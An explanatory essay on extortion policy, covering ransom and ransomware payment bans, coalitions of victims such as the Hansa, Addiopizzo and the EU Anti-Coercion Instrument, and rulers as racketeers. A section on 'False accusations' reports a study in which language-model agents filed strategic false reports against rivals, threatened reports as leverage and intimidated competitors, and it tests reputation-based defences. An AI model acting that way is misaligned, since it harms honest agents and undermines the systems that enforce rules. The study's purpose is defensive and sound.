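These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Brandt and colleagues estimate what happens after kidnappers win a concession, whoever makes it. The other researchers mostly ask whether citizens of countries with a strict policy are safer, and a strict policy doesn't stop all concessions. Jenkins, citing Brandt and colleagues, reports that between 2001 and 2013 kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 23.8% of cases involving citizens of ten countries thought to pay. That difference is smaller than the governments' public statements would suggest.

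Comparing nationalities can also miss much of the harm. If a group uses the ransom for a French hostage to kidnap more foreigners, some of them may be American. All foreigners are then in more danger, but the comparison wouldn't show the French at greater risk than others. Loertscher and Milton accept that ransoms might encourage kidnappers in this general way.

The totals also don't account for how many people were at risk. Suppose four times as many Americans as French citizens worked in dangerous places. New America's totals would then mean that each French citizen was about two and a half times as likely to be kidnapped as each American. That would be consistent with a large deterrent effect, although it could also reflect where the two groups worked.

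Brandt and colleagues' estimate is also open to doubt, because concessions may have become more common where kidnapping was already increasing for other reasons. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French colonies in North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. A statistical model cannot easily separate the effect of paying from the effect of being nearby.

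These findings can be reconciled. Paying probably encourages kidnapping, but one government's refusal may do little to protect its own citizens while other governments keep paying. Jenkins similarly considers the evidence that concessions encourage kidnappers stronger than the evidence that refusing deters them.

In Jenkins's account, catching kidnappers seems to matter more than forbidding payment. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, but kidnapping for money is uncommon there because the kidnappers are likely to go to prison. This may not apply to every kind of threatener. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings in their data, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

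There is much less doubt that American and British hostages fare badly. In New America's data, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria, while all four Americans died. Hostility to American and British foreign policy probably explains part of the gap. But Loertscher and Milton point out that jihadists also regard France as an enemy, and French hostages were much more likely to be released.

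### Britain's plan for ransomware

Ransomware gangs often work from countries that won't arrest them, which makes a rule that binds victims more attractive. Most of the gangs that attack Britain are based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The announcement, dated 3 December 2026, sets out a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies, including schools, councils and hospitals. The ban would also cover operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. It is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in its forthcoming National Security Bill.

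The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) argues that a ban should give gangs less reason to attack the organisations it covers and leave them with less money for further attacks. In a public consultation, 72% of respondents supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on those organisations. These are the opinions of people who chose to reply, so they are weak evidence of what gangs will do. North Carolina and Florida already forbid their public bodies to pay, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of the effect on attacks.

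The UK design has an obvious weakness, because a ban deters attackers only if they know that the victim can't pay. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government will tell infrastructure operators privately that the ban covers them, but will not publish a full list for security reasons. Gangs will know that a hospital is a public body, but they may not know whether a particular private company counts as critical infrastructure. Many attacks are also opportunistic, so a gang may not find out whom it has attacked until the files are locked.

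Exemptions could weaken the ban further. Some respondents to the consultation wanted them for cases with severe consequences, such as attacks on hospitals. Security Minister Dan Jarvis has promised "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions*. An exemption may save lives in a particular case, but attackers learn from it how much damage they must threaten before the government lets a victim pay.

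This conflict is sharpest in hospitals. In June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other pathology services for London hospitals. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, according to the ministerial statement *Cyber Security and Resilience* (UK Parliament, 2025). Paying might not have restored the systems any faster. But if a ransom is small compared with harm on this scale, a ban must prevent nearly all attacks on hospitals to make patients better off.

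The government is also making payments harder to hide. Medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours and send a further report after 28 days. Under an earlier proposal, victims outside the ban would have had to tell officials before paying, so that officials could block payments that broke sanctions. Martin notes that the new announcement doesn't mention this, and that victims will only have to disclose payments after making them. The reports will come too late to stop the payments, but they may still help the police find the gangs.

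### How threateners and victims adapt

Once Alice has threatened Bob, both of them may want to hide a payment. Some respondents to the British consultation worried that companies would pay through foreign entities. Jenkins warns that outlawing ransoms may lead people to negotiate in secret, and says that bans in Italy and Colombia had "little apparent effect". Secrecy can also hinder law enforcement, because negotiations can give the authorities information that helps them trace the kidnappers.

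Governments break their own rules too. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran so that Iran would help free American hostages in Lebanon. The kidnappers released some hostages but took others, so they still had people to trade. A central authority that enforced a payment ban on everyone else would also be tempted to pay if someone threatened something it cared about.

Threateners may also move to targets that can still pay. When Argentina's government refused to make concessions in the early 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Britain's ban could likewise push gangs towards businesses that it doesn't cover. That might be an improvement if a gang attacked a furniture shop instead of a hospital, but the shop would be harmed as a result of protecting the hospital.

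Ransomware negotiators quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* warn that some attackers may respond to a payment ban with more aggressive or more personal threats. A hospital manager who can't lawfully pay the ransom with the hospital's money might still pay it with their own if a gang threatened their family.

A payment ban does little against threateners who want attention. Many of the kidnappings by Uruguay's guerrillas were for publicity and came with no demand. Jenkins adds that terrorists sometimes make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government.

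Even if a ban eventually works, the first victims suffer most of the harm, because threateners have to see people refuse before they believe that others will. France moved towards a stricter policy in 2010, making fewer ransom payments and attempting more rescues. New America's data include 16 French hostages who died, 12 of them after this change. Some of the 12 died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for those attempts, so refusing to pay was not the only cause. France also went on paying some ransoms, so its hostages faced more danger but the government did not gain a firm reputation for refusing.

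Walter Block, the economist who defends blackmail, and his co-author Tinsley object that laws against paying ransoms punish the victim instead of the criminal. They accept that a payment may endanger others, but still find such laws hard to justify. A government could answer part of this objection by compensating victims who obey the ban. That would spread the cost among everyone who benefits and give victims less reason to pay in secret. Compensation could cover Bob's $10,000, but it couldn't make up for the death of a hostage. Victims who expected full compensation might also take less care to protect themselves.

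The first victims might be spared if they were artificial agents that could prove they couldn't pay. But Alice could ask for something other than money. Brazil's guerrillas wanted prisoners released, and Croatian hijackers in 1976 got five newspapers to print their manifesto. Alice might demand computing time, private information or support in a vote from an artificial agent. A ban would have to cover all of these, and an enforcer would often struggle to tell a forced concession from an ordinary favour.

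## Have coalitions of victims beaten extortioners?

Where no government can forbid the targets of extortion to pay, the targets can still agree to resist together and to penalise any member who gives in. Medieval merchants, shopkeepers in Palermo and the member states of the European Union have all tried something like this, and the merchants probably had the most success.

### Merchants against rulers

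A medieval ruler could promise foreign merchants safety and then rob them once they arrived, or let the local people do it. In Boston, England, in about 1241, English traders quarreled with a group of Flemish merchants over a loan, then beat them and took their money and silver cups. Merchants could rarely count on an army from home, but they could stay away, which deprived the ruler of their tolls.

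Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that this threat was too weak if merchants acted separately. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later book chapter by Greif, restates the model. Trade creates the most total value at the point where one more merchant would add nothing. At that point the ruler loses almost nothing if a single merchant leaves, so the ruler can safely mistreat a few.

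Suppose that 100 merchants do £10,000 of trade a year in a port. The ruler takes a toll of 10% and spends half of it protecting them, keeping £500. Each extra merchant adds less trade than the one before, so 94 merchants would still do £9,964 of trade. If the ruler stops protecting six merchants, he saves £30 at once. If only those six stay away afterwards, he loses £1.80 a year, which is worth about £16 today if he values each year's income 10% less than the previous year's.

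Word of mouth doesn't solve the problem, because even if each victim persuades one friend to stay away too, the ruler can still profit by mistreating one or two merchants at a time. An embargo by everyone would cost the ruler far more, but merchants would be tempted to break it. As merchants leave, the ruler has more to lose from driving away any of those who remain, and can therefore credibly promise to treat them well. In this example, 94 merchants could ignore the embargo and trade safely, each protected only by the threat to leave.

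| Response when the ruler stops protecting six merchants | Ruler saves | Ruler loses, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Only the six stay away | £30 | £16 |
| All declare an embargo, but the other 94 accept offers of safe trade | £30 | £16 |
| All 100 stay away | £30 | £4,500 |

Merchants therefore needed an organisation that could declare an embargo and make its own members obey. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, and a merchant who defied the guild could lose those rights. Under Flemish rules from 1240, merchants who ignored a ban could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others. Genoa strictly enforced its embargo on the Persian city of Tabriz. In 1343, officials investigated a sick merchant who had passed through the city on his way home, and acquitted him because he had carried no goods.

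The history of German merchants in Bruges fits the model well. Any German trader in the city could join their association, called a *Kontor*. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they moved their business to Aardenburg together with most of the other foreign merchants, and they came back two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans. According to Greif, this was because the *Kontor* had no power over Germans outside Bruges, so it couldn't stop them from coming to trade there during a future embargo.

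The German towns soon acquired that power. In 1284 they placed an embargo on Norway, whose people had plundered a German ship. Merchants from Bremen refused to take part, and the other towns expelled them from every *Kontor*. When the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own in 1307, the city came to terms within two years and kept its word for decades. In 1358 the Hansa, the league of German towns, declared another embargo and threatened to exclude for ever any town or merchant that broke it. Cologne turned down an offer of special privileges from Bruges, and Bruges gave way in 1360.

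Bruges treated well-organised foreigners better than badly organised ones, which suggests that organisation helped. But the German towns were also growing over this period, which would have made their boycotts more costly for Bruges. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute part of the theory. They argue that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but didn't need to punish members for breaking embargoes. The cases of Bremen and Cologne suggest that the Germans, at least, thought such punishment mattered.

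Other historians have seen the guilds mainly as a way to win privileges and keep prices high. Greif replies that rulers would hardly have helped foreign merchants to organise if the guilds did nothing else. Both accounts may be right about different periods, since the Hansa later used its power to crush competing traders. According to a chronicler, its embargo on Norway also caused a famine, which must have harmed many people who had never attacked a ship.

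### A public list of shops that refuse to pay

Merchants could take their goods to another port, but a shopkeeper in Palermo can't easily leave the Mafia's territory. Gunnarson's *Changing the Game* cites court evidence that protection payments, known locally as *pizzo*, averaged about €600 a month, ranging from €32 for a tobacconist to €27,200 for a big supermarket. In the early 1990s the businessman Libero Grassi tried to rally others against the *pizzo*. None supported him, and the Mafia murdered him in August 1991.

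Addiopizzo ("goodbye, *pizzo*") began in 2004, after friends who were thinking of opening a pub were advised to budget for protection money. They covered the city centre with stickers saying that a people who pays the *pizzo* has no dignity. They then recruited customers before recruiting shops. In May 2005, 3,500 consumers declared their support in a newspaper. A year later Addiopizzo published the names of the first 100 firms that refused to pay, so none of them was as isolated as Grassi had been.

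Members display a sticker in their window, and Addiopizzo asks consumers to shop with them. It also helps firms report extortion and supports them in court. Joining can still harm a firm. An early version of a study by Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues (2015) mentions intimidation, possible trouble with bank loans, and a bakery that lost customers because it had joined. However, according to a declaration on Addiopizzo's website, mafiosi avoid retaliating against member firms because this would attract the police.

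*Resisting the extortion racket* (Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues, 2018) examines which firms join the coalition. An earlier version of the paper describes a sample of 150 member companies and 483 others in Palermo. Firms were more likely to join if they were younger, had more employees and had more human capital, which the researchers estimated from staff costs. Construction firms and firms with more assets were less likely to join. Members also tended to come from more educated and developed districts.

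Battisti and colleagues think firms weigh the risks of openly resisting extortion against the benefits. A company with valuable premises has more to lose in a fire, and one in an educated district can expect more support from its customers. The study doesn't rule out other explanations, but it raises a difficulty for coalitions of victims. Baumann expects the most vulnerable agents to have the most reason to resist extortion, but in Palermo the firms with the most valuable premises seem to have been less willing to resist openly.

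It is harder to say whether Addiopizzo has reduced payments. Lipari and Andrighetto (2020), in *The change in social norms in the Mafia's territories*, conclude that it has, partly by changing the norm that businesses should pay. But estimates from before and after 2010 all put the share of Palermo businesses that pay at around 80%. These rough figures come from different sources, so there could have been a moderate fall that they don't show. By May 2012 Addiopizzo's list had about 820 entries, though some firms were listed several times, once for each branch. *Social change and anti-mafia movements* (2019) compares maps of extortion and membership in Palermo between 2004 and 2015 and finds large differences between districts, but describes the data as problematic.

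The Barcelona School of Economics' *Coordinating against the Mafia* describes a planned field experiment that might have given a clearer answer. It was meant to test whether better information and easier coordination would make member firms more active and change how people saw the *pizzo*. The experiment has no results, because lockdown stopped the fieldwork and every shop that had agreed to take part later closed for good. Preliminary evidence from the project showed that many member firms didn't advertise their membership, and that members underestimated how many of their neighbours had joined. A firm may therefore feel more alone than it is, and by hiding its own membership sticker it gives its neighbours the same impression.

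Membership in Addiopizzo doesn't prove that a firm has stopped paying either. Some firms have joined to conceal their links with the Mafia, and Addiopizzo has expelled a few of them. It investigates applicants' finances but can't be sure of catching secret cash payments.

### Two simulations of a protection racket

Because data on extortion are poor, researchers have built agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simple agents interact. *Simulating protection rackets* (Nardin, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) describes one such model, the Palermo Scenario, which includes businesses, consumers, mafiosi, the state and an organisation like Addiopizzo. Businesses decide whether to pay, whether to report demands and whether to join the organisation. Consumers compare prices but may also avoid shops that pay.

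These decisions depend partly on money and partly on how strong social norms appear to be. An agent takes a norm more seriously if it sees others following it, sees people punished for breaking it, or hears others call for it. The norms can conflict, since one is to pay and keep quiet while another is to refuse and go to the police. When the state arrests a mafioso, it may learn which firms have been paying and press them to testify, which can lead to further cases. Publicity about the arrest can also strengthen the norm against paying. The model simplifies in the coalition's favour by letting only firms that have refused to pay join, so the coalition has no double-dealing members like those Addiopizzo had to expel.

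Elsenbroich (2016), in *The Addio Pizzo movement*, uses simpler rules to ask when an established racket collapses. The simulation has 1,000 businesses and ten mafiosi. Each business earns 400 units a month, of which the Mafia demands 100, and the damage from a punishment is set at 1,000,000 to represent fear of the Mafia. A business pays if

P × D ≥ E

where P is its estimate of the chance of punishment, D is the damage and E is the *pizzo*. With these numbers, it pays if it sees even a one in 10,000 chance of punishment.

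When a business sees the Mafia punish a neighbour, it raises its estimate of the risk of punishment to 100%. It then divides that estimate by 1.1 for each day without another punishment, so the estimate takes about 97 days to fall below one in 10,000. One visible attack can therefore keep a whole neighbourhood paying for more than three months, which explains how a racket can survive with very little violence.

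Elsenbroich then changes the rule in two ways. Under "normative" reasoning, a business divides P by the number of neighbours it sees refusing. Under "team reasoning", it multiplies E by the size of the group it feels part of, as if it were deciding whether the whole group should pay.

Neither change has much effect alone, but together they can destroy the racket. Elsenbroich found a significant effect only when groups had at least about 180 members. In a group of that size, a business that uses only team reasoning pays if the chance of punishment is at least 1.8%. If it also reasons normatively and can see 56 others refusing, it refuses even right after witnessing an attack. Its refusal encourages others, and eventually the mafiosi can no longer punish everyone.

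Policing alone also did little to established rackets. Making punishment more expensive for the Mafia hardly reduced payments, because the Mafia rarely needed to punish anyone. Putting some mafiosi under surveillance, so they could demand money but not punish, usually failed too, because businesses still feared the others. But when businesses used both kinds of reasoning, taking three of the ten mafiosi out of action reduced payments considerably. Elsenbroich concludes that established rackets are hard to undermine unless civic resistance and law enforcement work together.

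The model doesn't show how large these effects would be in Palermo. Its figure for damage is arbitrary, and each mafioso can punish only one business a day, which makes mass refusal safer. The team-reasoning rule also multiplies the *pizzo*, but not the expected damage, by the size of the group. That is reasonable if the Mafia can attack only a few members, but much too optimistic if it can attack all of them. In a set of real Sicilian cases that Elsenbroich cites, 63% of threats against property ended in damage, most often by arson.

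The general conclusion is still plausible. Before 1992, Italy often fined businesses that paid the Mafia, with little success, partly because people feared the Mafia more than the state. Since then, the state has offered protection and compensation to those who resist. Addiopizzo also grew while the police were arresting leading Mafia bosses, which may have made refusal less dangerous. It is therefore hard to say how much of any improvement was due to the movement.

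### States with no ruler above them

No police force protects states from threats by stronger states, but Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter (1945) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. States may therefore still threaten to defend themselves.

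The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) is meant to take away the reward for extortion. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it through an unlawful threat or use of force. If Alice and Bob were states and she forced him to sign over a province, the law would still treat the province as his, but that wouldn't get it back for him. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this, even if that member made the threat.

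These rules also do little against economic pressure. Some states wanted the Vienna Convention to cover it, but they got only a separate declaration condemning it. On the usual reading, a trade deal that a state signs to escape tariffs is valid.

The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument is meant to fill part of this gap. The law came into force in December 2023, after which, as Hajdari (2026) explains, the EU could answer pressure on one member as a single market of 450 million consumers. It applies when a country outside the EU uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a change of policy. The process has four main steps:

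1. The European Commission takes up to four months to examine whether coercion has occurred.
2. The member states vote on the finding. It needs the support of 55% of them, which means 15 out of 27, representing 65% of the EU's population.
3. The EU tries to settle the matter through talks.
4. If talks fail, it can impose countermeasures, such as tariffs or limits on investment and access to its market.

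The details of the examination and vote come from Invezz's *What is EU's anti-coercion instrument, and can it stop Trump on Greenland?* (2026). The EU can also demand reparations, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, and must end its countermeasures once the coercion stops. That rule matters because the other country has little reason to back down if it expects the countermeasures to continue.

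In January 2026 President Trump vowed to impose rising tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, until the United States was allowed to buy Greenland, according to Reuters' *Trump's Greenland tariffs prompt calls for unprecedented EU counter-steps* (2026). This was an unusually clear case of coercion, and the research institute Bruegel urged the EU to treat it as such. Member governments decided to try talks first, according to Euronews' *EU holds back trade ‘bazooka’ as it seeks diplomatic solution* (2026). The EU had also considered using its anti-coercion instrument against Trump's tariffs in 2025 and decided against it, as Fortune (2026) noted.

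More threats followed. On 7 May 2026 Trump gave the EU until 4 July to carry out the previous year's trade deal or face much higher tariffs, and President Macron of France urged the EU to use the instrument, according to Wang Jing (2026) in the Chinese magazine *Banyuetan*. That case is less clear than Greenland, because the United States could say it was only enforcing an agreement. The EU could answer that it had made the agreement under the threat of tariffs. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports another threat, against EU countries planning new taxes on digital services.

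The EU appears not to have used the instrument against any of these threats. By January 2026 it had never used the instrument at all, and in November *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) still described the main question as whether member states could agree to use it. The instrument may have prevented some threats that nobody knows about, but it clearly hasn't prevented all of them.

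One reason for the hesitation is that coercion usually hurts only a few members at a time. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* (2026) examines 27 episodes of economic coercion against EU states since 2016. The states targeted or particularly exposed never made up the majority needed for a finding of coercion. The broadest case involved seven states, and 12 of the EU's 27 members don't appear in the data. The targets always needed votes from governments that hadn't been threatened but would share the cost of a trade war.

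The paper proposes that the Commission should decide whether coercion has occurred, while member states keep control over any retaliation. A finding of coercion alone costs nothing, but governments now vote on it with the possible costs of retaliation in mind. The Commission is also planning a separate instrument, due on 9 December 2026, that is expected to let it restrict access to the EU market before an investigation is complete, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. (2026). Acting faster may help, but it won't make members who haven't been threatened more willing to take part.

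### Why members stayed

The coalitions gave their members quite different reasons to hold together.

| Coalition | Benefits of membership | Public commitment | Penalty for breaking ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Hansa | trading privileges abroad | embargoes that bound every town | expulsion, possibly for ever |
| Addiopizzo | sympathetic customers, legal help and perhaps fewer demands | name on a public list | removal from the list |
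| EU under the Anti-Coercion Instrument | the single market, however a member votes | a law allowing joint action but not requiring it | none for voting against action |

The Hansa had the strongest hold on its members because a city that was expelled lost the benefits of membership. Cologne would have gained from trading with Bruges during the embargo, but it would have lost its place in a network of ports. The Hansa's leaders could have used the threat of expulsion just as easily to enforce an unjust embargo.

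Addiopizzo can't punish anyone so severely. A firm that leaves loses some customers and support, which many firms probably fear less than arson. Public commitment seems to matter more than this penalty. A mafioso who asks a listed firm for money is more likely to be reported, so each member has some reason to stay on the list even if others leave. This protection is weaker in districts with few members, where new members are needed most.

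The EU has solved the problem that troubled the Hansa. Its tariffs apply at a common border, so once the tariffs are in force, a single member can't easily offer the other side better terms. But the EU still has to agree to act, and a government that votes against acting keeps all the benefits of the single market. This is second-order free riding, and the EU has no penalty equivalent to the Hansa's expulsion of Bremen. The Commission has announced a "solidarity mechanism" to help members that face coercion or retaliation. If it covered enough of their losses, these members could be more willing to resist, but it would also put a larger burden on the members whose votes they need.

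A coalition's boycott can hurt a threatener only if the threatener wants to keep dealing with its victims. Bruges needed foreign trade, and the Mafia needs a regular income from shops. A threatener that makes one enormous demand and has no further use for its victims would lose little if they all refused to deal with it afterwards.

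## Could the enforcers become extortioners?

When a boycott can't stop a threatener, someone has to accuse, judge and penalise it, and each of these powers can also be used to make threats. If Alice's accusation alone can get Bob expelled from a market, she can extort him by threatening to accuse him instead of threatening to destroy his money.

### False accusations

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, gave language models this kind of power. They ran three simulations in which agents competed for rewards. In one, agents posted advertisements on social media and simulated users voted for their favourites. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and competed for votes. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake, which they could empty by overfishing. All the agents received rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and could report others for breaking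 them. At first, the platform removed any agent that was reported, and that agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

Half the agents behaved well. Ye and Steinhardt created the bad half by either telling a model to win at all costs or fine-tuning it on examples of bad advice and insecure code. The fine-tuning had nothing to do with advertising, chatbots or fishing. Nobody taught these agents to file false reports, but they did so in the social media and chatbot simulations, where the platform removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as offenders. One advertiser decided to report an agent with a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

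The fine-tuned agents mostly filed accurate reports in the fishing simulation, which suggests that their false reports elsewhere were strategic. A fisher gains most from the removal of those who overfish, whereas an advertiser gains from the removal of any rival. Agents instructed to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports got most of the fishers removed within three rounds.

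Most of this was sabotage rather than extortion, because the accusers demanded nothing. But Ye and Steinhardt found rare cases in which agents used the threat of a report as leverage over competitors. Some agents also intimidated rivals directly or asked others to report a third agent. Giving in to this kind of threat may not help the target. If Bob's removal would win Alice more votes, she still has a reason to report him after he gives in.

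Ye and Steinhardt then tried several remedies. The simplest was to have a small language model check each report before removing anyone. They also tried removing agents whose reports failed the check, but this punished honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse. Their most reliable remedy gave each agent a score based on its record. For an agent with v accurate reports and f false ones, the score is

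(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × f(f + 1)/2)

where k sets how heavily false reports count. The first false report counts k times as much as an accurate one, the second 2k times, and so on. Every agent starts with a score of two thirds, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. If k is 3, one false report cuts the score to a third and a second cuts it to a sixth. An agent would need six accurate reports to recover from one false report, 18 to recover from two and 36 to recover from three. It therefore can't keep its influence for long by mixing true reports with false ones.

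The table shows how well each method singled out offenders when the bad agents were fine-tuned. A value of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| Response to a report | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the target at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check it, and remove the reporter if it fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
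| Use scores, with equal weight for true and false reports | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Use scores, with escalating penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent, but removing false reporters outright worked better against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system.

Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might fool the model that checks reports, and that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad. The scores also have two weaknesses against extortion. Alice's score falls only if she files a false report, so it doesn't fall if Bob pays for her silence. And if Bob has broken the rules, an accurate report would raise her score, so her threat to report him is believable and she can charge him for keeping quiet. He then stays in the market, and she has a reason to find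 more offenders and not report them.

### Judges who can ruin a reputation

Someone has to check the reports and keep the records, and whoever does so has more power than any accuser. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) studies such a position using the example of medieval merchants. These merchants developed their own commercial code, the law merchant, and brought their disputes to judges who were often merchants themselves. The judges had little power over a trader who had already gone home.

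In each round of the model, every trader meets a partner they have never met before. In one example, if an honest trade is worth $100 to each side, a trader who cheats an honest partner gets $200 instead. Traders don't know how a new partner has behaved before, so without a judge everyone cheats. The judge charges each trader $50 to look up a partner's record. If the partner then cheats, the victim can appeal, and the judge orders the cheat to pay damages. The cheat can refuse, but the judge records the unpaid debt, and later partners won't trade with the cheat.

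Suppose Bob gains an extra $100 by cheating. Damages of $100 would cancel that gain, and he will pay them if his future trade is worth at least $100 to him. After the judge's fee, that trade is worth $50 a round. If he values each round two thirds as much as the one before, all his future trade is worth $100 to him today, which is just enough. Traders also have a reason to pay for the records, because anyone who doesn't pay can't appeal, so partners will cheat them.

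Suppose the judge is corrupt and threatens to record a false debt against Bob unless he pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that Bob may do best to refuse and stay away for that round, even if nobody else hears about the threat. He expects a judge who has taken one bribe to keep demanding more until his future profits are gone. If he pays, he might as well cheat today's partner and never come back, which earns him at most $150 after the judge's fee. If he refuses, he loses today's trade but keeps all the later ones, which are worth at least $150 to him if he values each round at least three quarters as much as the one before. Traders therefore need to be somewhat more patient to withstand a corrupt judge than to trade under an honest one.

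The fee keeps the judge honest, because a judge who threatens Bob gets no bribe and loses a customer for that round. Losing that fee would matter much less to a judge with another source of income. The judge's honesty also depends on what Bob expects. If Bob thought a single bribe would settle the matter, he would gain by paying anything up to $50.

Milgrom and colleagues found it harder to stop judges from taking bribes from guilty traders. A trader with an unpaid debt could earn $150 by cheating again and share it with a judge who hid the debt. Both would gain at the expense of the trader's next partner, who wouldn't know about the debt. A judge who enforced a ban on extortion would face the same temptation, because Alice could use some of what she had extorted to buy a clean record.

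The model also faces a historical objection. Its main inspiration was the Champagne fairs in France, but *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* finds that public institutions enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled entry and locked up cheats. The model still explains how a judge without an army could keep order, but the fairs are doubtful evidence that any judge did so.

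### Rulers as racketeers

A ruler who can lock up cheats can also rob honest traders. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, Tilly (1985) argues that European states grew in much the same way as protection rackets. Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for reducing it, whereas a legitimate protector guards people against a danger the protector didn't create. By this standard, many governments are at least partly racketeers, because they provoke the wars they protect people from and are often the biggest threat to their own citizens.

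Early European rulers hired pirates and bandits when it suited them. The line between lawful and unlawful force became clear only as kings disarmed their rivals, for example when the Tudors broke up the private armies of English lords. Disarming rivals also made the king's protection harder to refuse.

Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane to show where the profit comes from. A prince spends £50 million on defending and controlling his subjects, collects £75 million in taxes, and keeps the other £25 million as tribute. The size of the tribute depends on who owns the government. Citizens would want to keep the cost and the tribute low, while a selfish monarch would maximize the tribute. Officials who ran the government for themselves would also pay themselves more. But Tilly thinks popular resistance forced rulers to accept limits on their power. He says the essay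 is an analogy and contains "no evidence worthy of the name".

Olson (1993) makes a stronger case for the racketeer in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, but most people there apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so people have little reason to produce. A "stationary bandit" earns more by taking only a share and keeping other thieves out, because people then have a reason to work.

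The stationary bandit's interests only partly match those of its subjects. Suppose the bandit collects a third of all income. Spending another dollar on public order then benefits the bandit only if it raises total income by more than $3. A racket that destroyed $2 of income for every dollar it would cost to suppress could therefore survive indefinitely. The bandit also keeps raising taxes until a further increase would reduce revenue.

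A ruler who expects to lose power soon behaves worse. If a vineyard is worth $1,000 and yields $100 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last only a year gains more by seizing it than by taxing it. Olson says an autocrat who doesn't care about the future becomes a roving bandit again. Rulers may also want things other than money. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit too much like a profit-maximising business, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples.

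### One racket or many?

Even a ruler who cares only about money can leave people worse off than they would be without one. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) gives an example in which people choose to be peasants or bandits, and a peasant who worked full time could produce $100. Without a ruler, peasants spend half their time guarding their crops, produce $50 and lose half to bandits, so they keep $25. Half the population become bandits and also earn $25 each.

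A ruler then takes over and drives out the bandits, but is better than they were at taking crops. Peasants now spend two thirds of their time protecting what they have, produce about $33 and keep less than $15. Although they are completely safe from bandits, they are about 41% poorer. Total output may still rise because former bandits now farm, so a growing economy doesn't prove that the subjects have gained. Konrad and Skaperdas attribute the peasants' loss to the ruler's great power to extract wealth and inability to credibly promise not to use it. If the ruler is only as good as the bandits at taking crops, peasants keep the same $25 as before and the ruler takes all the gains from better protection.

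Competition between lords doesn't help in this model. Peasants can't leave, so lords have no reason to attract them with lower taxes and instead hire soldiers to fight each other over who gets to tax the peasants. New lords keep joining in until nearly all the gains from suppressing banditry have gone into fighting. Groups of peasants who govern themselves would do best if nobody attacked them. But they have to stay small to limit free riding, and in the examples Konrad and Skaperdas consider, small groups can't survive among larger predators.

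A simulation by Nardin, Andrighetto and colleagues, in *From Anarchy to Monopoly*, is more favourable to a single extortioner. They based it on the early Sicilian Mafia and began with 20 extorters and 2,000 businesses. Each extorter had a fixed policy for what share of a business's income to demand and how severely to punish businesses that didn't pay. Most businesses faced several demands at once. The researchers compared three versions of the simulation, running each 50 times.

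| Version | What happened | Businesses left |
|---|---|---|
| Extorters don't fight each other | all the businesses fail by about round 700, and then the extorters do too | 0 |
| Extorters fight for businesses that didn't pay them | one extorter remains | about 1,297 |
| Extorters also fight to protect businesses that paid them | one extorter remains | about 1,720 |

Businesses were clearly better off under the monopoly than when they paid several extorters at once. The winning extorter also ended up about 55% richer with active protection than without it. But the policy that tended to last longest demanded 40% of income and took 100% from those who refused, while extorters that demanded only 10% usually disappeared sooner.

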